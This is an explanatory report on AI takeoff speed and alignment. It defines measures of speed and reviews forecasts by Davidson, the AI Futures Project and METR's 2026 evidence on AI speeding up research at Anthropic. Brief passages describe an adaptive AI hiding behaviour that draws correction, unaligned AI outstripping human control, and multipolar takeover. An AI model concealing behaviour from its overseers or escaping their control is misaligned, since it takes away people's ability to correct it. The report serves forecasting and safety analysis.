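# Whether AI takeoff is more likely to be fast and unaligned or slow and aligned

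## The question, its terms and the four combinations

Artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period between AI that can do most of the work of AI research and superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it will last and whether the resulting AI will do what people want. A fast or slow takeoff could end in AI that does what people want or AI that doesn't, so there are four combinations. The dispute is mostly about whether a fast takeoff ending in AI with unintended aims is more likely than a slow takeoff ending in AI that serves the people it answers to.

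Takeoff is traditionally measured from "human-level AI", which is hard to date because AI passes people at some tasks long before others. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones inside an AI company instead. Its Automated Coder is the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers with no humans over the world's best human researchers with no AI. Takeoff, as defined above, starts somewhere between these two milestones, so a forecast that counts from the Automated Coder will give a slightly longer takeoff.

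*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places a milestone just before superintelligence called top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets superintelligence well above this, twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. In *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) describe superintelligence more loosely as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

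The main reason to think takeoff could be short is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI. A company's AI writes the code and runs the experiments for its successor, the successor does the same job better, and so on. This doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* includes Eric Drexler's view that self-improvement is a continuum, ranging from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving itself with minimal outside help.

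The length of takeoff then depends on whether the loop speeds up. Suppose that AI capability, measured on an agreed scale, doubles in six months, and that each later doubling takes two thirds as long as the one before. The next two would take four months and a little under three. The total, 6 + 4 + 2.7 + …, approaches 18 months, so in theory any number of doublings fits within that time. In practice, progress continues until it meets some limit. If every doubling takes as long as the last, growth is exponential and there is no such deadline. If each takes longer, the loop loses momentum. In the AI Futures Project's model, the outcome depends on how fast AI gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, relative to how fast new ideas become harder to find.

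AI is aligned if it reliably tries to do what the people it answers to intend, including when nobody is watching and when it is more capable than they are. The definition says "tries" because an aligned AI can still make mistakes. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, describes an aligned superintelligence in its introduction as one that does what we ask, the way we mean it. Unaligned AI (many writers say "misaligned") pursues aims its developers did not intend. It need not be hostile. Some cases are hard to classify, such as an AI that faithfully carries out a terrible order.

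| | Aligned AI | Unaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Superintelligence arrives within about two years and tries to do what the people it answers to intend. | Superintelligence arrives within about two years with aims its developers did not intend, and they have had little time to notice. |
| Slow takeoff | Superintelligence arrives after years of gradual progress, and its developers have used the time to get its aims right. | Superintelligence arrives after years of gradual progress, and its aims are still wrong, whether or not anybody knows it. |

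The two most disputed combinations differ in both speed and alignment, so evidence against a fast, unaligned takeoff is not automatically evidence for a slow, aligned one. It may instead make a fast, aligned takeoff or a slow, unaligned one more likely. Speed also doesn't determine whether the AI is aligned. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario, has both a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending, based on roughly the same premises.

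### Measures of speed

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is clock time. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom linked these bands to what people could do in the time. Over decades, for example, governments can react and developers can test each step before taking the next. Cotton-Barratt and Ord used only two bands, fast (days to months) and slow (years or decades). Usage still varies. A commenter on the forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* observed that one person may use "slow" to mean more than ten years while another uses it to mean more than six months.

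Clock time also depends on the chosen starting point. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to when it could automate all of them. This interval includes years of progress that would come before takeoff under a definition that starts at human-level AI.

Other researchers classify takeoffs by the shape of the progress curve. A takeoff is continuous if AI progress roughly follows the trend extrapolated from earlier progress, and discontinuous if some advance pushes it far above that trend. Katja Grace, who studied such jumps in other technologies, measured them by how many years of progress at the previous rate would have produced the same gain. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses weapons to show the contrast. Guns at first competed poorly with the crossbow and improved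 through many separate inventions, so their overall progress looks continuous. Nuclear weapons are different because a chain reaction requires several breakthroughs to be in place together. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued in 2008 that self-improving AI would be more like nuclear weapons, and that the cycle of self-improvement should either fizzle out quickly or lead to explosive growth.

Whether a takeoff counts as continuous depends on which past trend one extrapolates. Someone who extrapolated the eighteenth century's rate of progress would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution, but over a long enough span of economic history, both fit a single accelerating curve. A continuous takeoff can also happen very quickly.

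Many writers came to use "slow" to mean continuous, though a continuous takeoff may well reach any given level of AI sooner. Progress picks up early if weak AI helps with research, whereas little happens before the last insight arrives if AI is useless for research until then. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a graph in which the "slow" curve is higher than the "fast" one at every point. The post on "slow" as a terrible term proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, partly because policymakers might hear "slow" and assume they have plenty of time.

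Economic growth gives a third measure. By Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far above anything in modern experience, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring drastic change. The research group AI Impacts found only two periods when gross world product seems to have doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a span four times as long: between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow by this standard.

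Output can lag far behind technology, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. If AI accounts for 2 units of a 102-unit world economy and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3%, total output in successive years is 102, 123, 306 and 2,109. AI's growth rate never changes, but output doubles in one year without a four-year doubling beforehand, so the takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's test.

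Ajeya Cotra also prefers to look at effects in the outside world, but measures physical technology instead of output. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all the intellectual work in them. The version on Planned Obsolescence compares answers from one fixed starting date. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions appear in months or even days. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, so the same transformation takes years.

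The remaining measure is whether one project pulls far ahead of the rest. This was the central issue in the debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to outstrip the world's ability to control it, a scenario known as a "hard" takeoff or "foom". Hanson expected many projects to advance more or less together. People often associate Hanson with slow takeoff, even though he also argued that AI could make the economy double in a matter of months. A lead matters more when technology advances faster. In Cotra's example, a six-month lead in AI becomes a centuries-long lead in weapons.

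### One takeoff under several labels

In one hypothetical case, takeoff lasts 18 months. In January of some year, AI at each of three companies can do most of the work of AI research. By the middle of the following year, all three have superintelligence, with no company more than a few weeks ahead. Capability follows a curve that forecasters had extrapolated from the acceleration of earlier years. AI could do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks three years before that January, and it can do all of them nine months after. World output grows 3% a year before the takeoff and only 8% a year during it, because factories and laws change slowly. Then superintelligence starts work on factories, and output doubles within a year.

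| Measure | What decides it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's bands | 18 months lies within "months or years" | Moderate |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord's bands | 18 months lies between "months" and "years" | Unclear |
| Davidson's interval | Nearly four years from 20% of tasks to 100% | Slow, if the line is at two years |
| Continuity | Progress stayed on its trend | Continuous, which many people call slow |
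| Christiano's test | No four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling | Fast |
| One project far ahead | Three companies finished almost together | Soft, which many people also call slow |

Two people could agree on every event in this story and still disagree about whether takeoff was fast. Small changes to the story can also change one label without changing the others. If weaker AI had already pushed world growth to 19% a year for the four years before that January, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test, but the 18-month period would be unchanged. If one company had kept its methods secret and finished half a year early, the takeoff might have been hard in Yudkowsky's sense, with no change in world output until it was over.

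The 18-month figure is close to a forecast that people have discussed seriously. *AI 2027* describes a takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Their preliminary figure in July 2026 was about 75%, which would shorten the takeoff to 16 months.

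From here on, a takeoff is fast if it takes less than about two years and slow if it takes longer, regardless of its shape or who leads. Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but two years separates the people who disagree, whereas Bostrom's "moderate" band includes nearly every forecast now in dispute, from several months to several years. Two years also falls between the one-year and three-year marks for which the AI Futures Project publishes probabilities. Any other sense in which an author uses "fast" or "slow" needs to be stated, because a probability for fast takeoff by Christiano's test is not a probability for takeoff in under two years.

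### Takeoff speed and timelines

People in this field use "timelines" to mean how soon takeoff will begin, not how long it will last. For example, in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone could accept that timeline and still expect superintelligence to take another ten years. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI hold a similar view, expecting very capable AI soon and a transformed world much later.

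The reverse pairing, a distant but fast takeoff, is just as coherent. One commenter on the "terrible term" post supposed that superintelligence takes about 10³⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and the first AI able to transform the economy about a third as many. Nobody can yet afford that much computation, so both could be decades away and still arrive a year apart.

Researchers disagree about whether short timelines make a slow takeoff more or less likely. Cotra thinks that anyone who expects a slower takeoff should probably also expect it to begin later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* includes an argument that slow takeoff is more likely if timelines are short. The two views conflict partly because they hold different things fixed. If AI research is harder than people thought, takeoff will start later and take longer. *Will AI undergo discontinuous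 progress?* explains that if the difficulty stays the same but weak AI starts to help with research earlier, progress becomes smoother and the whole process finishes sooner.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has drawn a two-by-two matrix of timelines against takeoff speed. Unlike the table above, it does not include alignment. Takeoff speed probably matters more than timelines to how events unfold. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a scenario set around 2027, predicts that many of its dynamics would be similar in 2030 or 2035. It says its course depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the date.

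### What "adaptive" means

People sometimes ask whether a fast takeoff of *adaptive*, unaligned AI is more likely than a slow takeoff of aligned AI. "Adaptive" has no settled meaning here, and two readings of it have different implications for the answer.

On one reading, "adaptive" describes the AI. An adaptive AI keeps learning or improving itself while in use, so its behaviour changes in response to attempts to correct it. It may change in the way its developers wanted, or it may learn which behaviour attracts correction and hide it. On the other reading, society adapts. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA says the key advantage of a slow takeoff is time to adapt, since people who find a flaw in their safety methods can fix it before AI becomes much more powerful. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the opposite case, in which the world must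 handle large problems far faster than human institutions are designed to.

This report uses the first reading, because "adaptive" stands next to "unaligned" in the phrase and both words describe the AI. The nearest technical idea is online or continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from experience after release. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo names this as one of two especially plausible limitations of current AI methods (the other is the amount of data they need), but says human-level continual learning may be only a few years off. He also doubts that AI needs it to speed up AI research dramatically.

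If that doubt is right, "adaptive" is an extra condition, because fast takeoff does not imply adaptive AI. A company could go from automated research to superintelligence in a year through a series of separately trained models, none of which learns anything after release. Adaptive AI could also be aligned. A fast takeoff of adaptive, unaligned AI therefore requires three conditions to hold together, so it cannot be more likely than a fast takeoff of unaligned AI in general.

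### What the scheme leaves out

Some people expect no takeoff. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* uses that phrase for the belief that economic growth will never accelerate to a very high rate, perhaps above 30% in one year, after powerful AI is developed. That belief is compatible with superintelligence eventually existing. Cotra suspects that most sceptics of the danger believe something close to this, that automated science would speed up research modestly, or would only keep it at its present pace when it would otherwise have stagnated. Under the definition used here, there is also no takeoff if AI takes over most research but never reaches superintelligence. Any probability given to these outcomes reduces the total for the four cells, so the four add up to 100% only if one assumes a takeoff.

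The table has no cell for partial alignment either. An AI might do what its developers intend in all its ordinary work but not in a few rare, high-stakes situations. Alignment can also change during a takeoff, because the AI at the end is not the one at the start, and an aligned system could build an unaligned successor by mistake. The table classifies the superintelligence at the end of this process as either aligned or unaligned, though alignment may be a matter of degree.

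The table also treats "the AI" as one thing, when there may be many systems with different aims. A commenter on *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* separates a collective takeoff, in which several systems advance without competing, from a multipolar one, in which they compete actively. The commenter considers the second the most worrying case for alignment, because the winner would have goals suited to winning. Cotton-Barratt and Ord see some advantages in having many systems, such as less exposure to a single point of failure. They also think a slow takeoff is more likely to produce them, since developers will license out copies and competitors will have time to catch up. The omission therefore matters more for the slow row of the table, but it affects the fast row too. Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* describes the quick but continuous takeoff that Davidson's report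 forecasts, in which people hand control of large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of nearly human ability. Some of those assistants could be aligned and others not.

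## How likely a fast takeoff is

The case for a fast takeoff depends mostly on recursive self-improvement. It assumes that AI will become able to do most of the work of AI research, that this research will make AI more capable, and that each gain in capability will speed up research more than the rising difficulty of further gains slows it down. Someone who accepts the first two premises but not the third should expect a burst of fast progress that loses momentum, perhaps well short of superintelligence.

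### The feedback argument

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so it is high when a lot of effort produces only a small gain. While humans do the research, optimisation power grows roughly as fast as companies can hire and equip researchers. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, every gain in its ability also raises optimisation power, and growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast.

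Nobody can directly measure how much AI progress speeds up research or how quickly ideas become harder to find, but an example shows how the two interact. Suppose a company keeps its stock of chips fixed and its AI does all the research. Each time the AI's capability doubles, it does twice as much research per month. But ideas become harder to find, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 6 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 4.5 months and the third about 3.4. Ten doublings take a little under 23 months.

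Now suppose that each doubling takes 2.5 times as much research as the last. The second doubling takes 7.5 months, the third takes 9.4, and the first ten together take more than 16 years. The AI does all the research in both cases, which differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find. The threshold between doublings that speed up and doublings that slow down is a factor of two, at which every doubling takes six months.

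Forecasters often state this condition as a rate of return, r, which is the number of times capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. With fixed chips and AI labour that grows in step with capability, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the two examples, r is about 1.7 and 0.76. An acceleration that needs no extra chips is called a "software-only" intelligence explosion, or singularity. It could still stop early. If r starts at 1.7 but falls below 1 after three doublings of capability, AI will by then be eight times as capable by this measure, which may or may not be enough for superintelligence.

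### What could hold the loop back

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. If a company had a million AI researchers but no new hardware, most of their experiments might have to wait. In one simple economic model, called Cobb–Douglas, research output is proportional to the square root of labour and the square root of experiment compute. Doubling the AI's labour without adding compute then multiplies research output by only about 1.4. In the favourable example above, each doubling would then take about 6% longer than the last, and ten doublings would take over six years instead of two.

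Better software can recover some of this loss, because more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. AI could also choose its experiments better, or work on problems that need more thought and less compute. But the square-root model may overstate the speed-up, since it lets extra labour make up for missing compute without limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds it plausible that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson also raises the possibility that much progress comes from algorithms that only emerge at larger scales of training, which a company with fixed chips could not reach. Takeoff could still be fast under a cap, since at five times today's pace, ten years of progress would take two.

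Some research tasks may also resist automation. If AI does nine tenths of the work instantly and humans do the rest at their old speed, research goes at most ten times as fast. In earlier work, Davidson argued that AI might automate many tasks long before the rest, because it does best where data are plentiful and answers are easy to check. Farming is a precedent. Most people worked the land in 1700, and people may since have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of that time, using methods that came nowhere near automating everything. Takeoff as defined here starts when AI can do *most* of the work of AI research, so tasks that resist automation would make it longer.

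Training also takes time, and a new idea often has to go into a training run before it makes an AI more capable. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added this delay to the AI Futures Project's model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. The delay counts heavily against a takeoff of days, but much less against one of 18 months.

The remaining obstacle is physical industry, including chip factories, which take years to build. On the slow view that Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence, the feedback loop has to wait for this industry. That would make takeoff slow if the software loop stalled, but a strong enough software loop would not have to wait for new factories. The supply of chips is also already growing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models takeoff on the assumption that a company's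 compute doubles every six months regardless of what its AI does. A stalled software loop could therefore pick up again as new chips arrived.

A shortage of compute for experiments seems the most serious of these obstacles to a takeoff of under two years. It applies inside the AI company from the first month, and automating more of the labour makes it worse.

### The dispute over precursors

Before there was much data, the best-known argument about takeoff speed was over what would come just before superintelligence. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. This AI would already transform the economy and warfare almost as much, so superintelligence would arrive in a world that AI had been changing for years. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage, and the two then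 debated it in 2021.

Yudkowsky agreed that precursors would exist but denied that their effects would be proportionate. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but produced very little power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. Human institutions could also limit the effects of precursors. An AI that can design a vaccine in an hour changes little if approval takes months, so economic growth might stay on trend until a system could get around such obstacles altogether.

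Much of the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky was about why only humans build nuclear plants when chimpanzee brains are built much like ours. Christiano's answer was that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Engineers try to make AI useful at every step, so he expected its usefulness to grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain produced an ability general enough for nuclear physics, and AI developers could come across a similar change.

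AI systems can already do a good deal of useful research work but not all of it, which is closer to what Christiano expected. Yudkowsky could still be right, because the sudden jump in capability he expected could still come. Even if Christiano was right that less capable systems would come first, takeoff could last less than two years.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson tried to estimate how long takeoff would last, measured as the time between an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and one that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second AI would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which is the compute used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Takeoff would then last nearly six years if effective compute rose fivefold each year, or two years if it rose a hundredfold. Davidson thought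 the true rate would probably be above fivefold and could reach a hundredfold.

In Davidson's model, progress speeds up as AI shows its economic value and companies spend more on chips and research, and as AI does a growing share of the research itself. In the simulations, this automation made AI advance about 2.5 times as fast from being able to do 20% of tasks in the economy to being able to do 100%. Davidson gave a 25% chance that this advance would take less than a year, a 50% chance of less than three years and an 80% chance of less than ten. For the same advance in AI research tasks alone, the chances fell to about 10%, 30% and 70%. AI research is probably easier to automate than most work, so its automation would already be well advanced by the time AI could do a fifth of everything else.

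Davidson's best guess was that the later step, from AI that can do every cognitive task to superintelligence, would take less than a year, because so much AI labour would suddenly be available for research.

The model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and newer data move the prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth in effective compute also shortens the time it takes to cross the gap. But the gap of 10,000 was a judgement based on rough comparisons, such as between chimpanzee and human brains, and a few years of faster progress don't show whether it was right.

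### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project models the automation of AI research in three stages. It estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive, how long AI will then take to match the best human researcher's taste, and what happens once humans no longer contribute to the research.

The first version forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive using measurements by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task that an AI can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human. The AI Futures Project extrapolated the trend in these estimates and adjusted it for changes in compute, the number of researchers and how much AI speeds up their work. Because it is unclear what length of task would amount to full automation, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other methods in August 2026, one based on revenue and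 one on how much AI speeds up coding.

In the coding method, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made coding twice as fast, a gain of 1 times the unaided speed. He estimated that this gain was doubling every five months and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. His median forecast from the full model was somewhat earlier, November 2027. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

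After the Automated Coder, faster coding matters less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Progress then depends mainly on research taste, since an AI with better taste learns more from each experiment. The returns condition therefore depends more on the quality of the research than on the amount of labour. If taste improves fast enough, progress can accelerate even without more chips or better coding. In some simulations, superintelligence follows within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher, while in others the feedback loop dies out and superintelligence arrives only after compute grows.

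In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43% in less than three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model left out AI's effects on chip production and the rest of the economy. Under the two-year definition, Lifland's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff was therefore between 30% and 60%.

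The AI Futures Project has also forecast the time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, which comes before superintelligence. Its median forecasts are between 9 and 18 months, but its 90th percentiles are much longer, between 3.6 and 15.5 years. On these forecasts, this part of takeoff will probably take less than two years, but has a one-in-ten chance of taking much longer. The spread is wide because a small change in the balance between taste and difficulty can determine whether the loop accelerates or dies out.

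Gan's model shows how uneven an 18-month takeoff could be. Gan takes that length from the AI Futures Project as a scenario and assumes that AI at the end makes research ten times as productive as at the start. The first half of the gain on the model's capability index takes about 15 months, and the second half takes about three. Someone watching the first year could therefore reasonably but wrongly conclude that the takeoff was slow.

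The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model's estimate of how long takeoff will last less than its estimate of when takeoff will start. Direct measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research therefore matter, but they were scarce until late 2026.

### METR's evidence from Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the fullest account of the numbers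 outside METR's own report. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. From October 2025, scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for overall progress were nearer 1.3 or 3.

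In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But readers cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic removed confidential material before publication. According to METR, the removed material included a majority of the evidence it found most informative, and much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

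Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimates that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Applying METR's 80% AI share to the extra 0.9 in its 1.9-fold estimate gives about the same answer, an increase of roughly 0.7. The result is sensitive to both numbers. With the same 80% share, AI alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast if the overall figure were 1.3, and 2.6 times as fast if it were 3.

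Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that even a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger boost to research labour. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Research needs experiments as well as labour, so in the square-root model, speeding up software two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labour. The easiest ideas also run out sooner at this pace, which raises Cotra's rough estimate of the labour increase to about tenfold.

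Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve. Self-reports are weak evidence, though, and others have been much lower. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), AI users estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, although the median speedup they reported was a factor of 3. Controlled trials have become harder to run. In a February progress report, METR (2026) concluded that newer AI sped up software developers, but that its trial probably understated the effect because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to help with.

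### Feedback or a one-off improvement

Faster progress is evidence for the feedback argument only if AI's own contribution caused it. A new training method could also raise the pace once without causing further acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that this happened at Anthropic. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when companies started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests it may be the same improvement arriving later.

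Other data are consistent with this. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and also attributed it to reasoning models. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration since October 2025 fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

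*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that public models alone could suggest a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's progress is now faster and disputes only the cause. METR itself thinks that something other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but it attributes most of the continuing acceleration to AI, and it saw private evidence on this that nostalgebraist did not.

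Progress over the next year or so should help distinguish the two explanations. If reinforcement learning caused a one-time speedup, progress should continue at about its present rate. If the feedback loop is the cause, progress should keep accelerating without any comparable change in method.

According to Davidson, better AI seems to supply far more research labour than he had previously expected, but how much extra research that labour produces is less clear. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, but a bottleneck that caps progress at several times today's pace would not show up yet. There is also slight evidence that research improves capabilities more than Davidson had thought. That evidence is stronger if AI did not supply the extra research effort, because ordinary effort must then have produced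 more progress than expected, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than before, but says it "could still go either way".

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested it soon might. The premise that AI can do most of the work of AI research is therefore close to true at Anthropic, but not clearly true yet. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is crossed when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it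 plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

### Faster progress in pretraining at OpenAI

The other new evidence comes from OpenAI and concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. The lines show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

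Such a sharp turn might be an early sign of the feedback loop, but it could also have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to make its pretraining runs much larger. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then used compute it already had, loss would drop steeply for a while without any help from AI. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any more dramatic explanation would have to be more convincing than this one.

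Loss falling seven times as fast also doesn't mean that AI capabilities are improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage at which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indexes of capability show no comparable break in trend. METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use long outputs, which a test of text prediction would miss. The broader measures have problems too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

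METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence about feedback than OpenAI's figures, because METR staff examined how Anthropic's researchers used AI. OpenAI's figures show a steep improvement in one part of training but give very little evidence of why it happened.

### The November 2026 forecasts

METR's report was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project changed its view in November. In August, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

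| Method | Estimated arrival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Ignores any further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the gains that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate the gains |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 | Ignores any further speed-up from automation |
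| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was already helping a year earlier |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Relies on a model that had thought this speed-up very unlikely |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several use Anthropic's data, and all cover either one company or the industry's leaders at one unusual moment. The February estimate is especially fragile because it comes from the small share of simulations in which AI was already unusually useful by November, and those simulations also tend to have AI with good research taste. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the estimate moved later, because the May figure implied slower growth than most of the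 remaining simulations had shown.

These dates are more about when takeoff begins than how long it lasts. The group's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI is better evidence of its length. Its members give a 35–65% chance that such AI will arrive before 2028 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the Automated Coder had not yet arrived in November 2026, reaching top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 would mean going from one to the other in less than 14 months. The group's numbers therefore imply at least a 35–65% chance that this part of takeoff is that short.

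The step from there to superintelligence would take more time. Even so, a takeoff of under two years now looks somewhat more likely than not, if nobody deliberately slows it. Lifland put the chance of this between 30% and 60% before METR's report, which gave good reason to think that AI contributes more to research than the model had assumed. The odds are not much higher because there is little evidence on how far research can outpace the supply of compute. If limited compute does stop the loop, takeoff could take many years.

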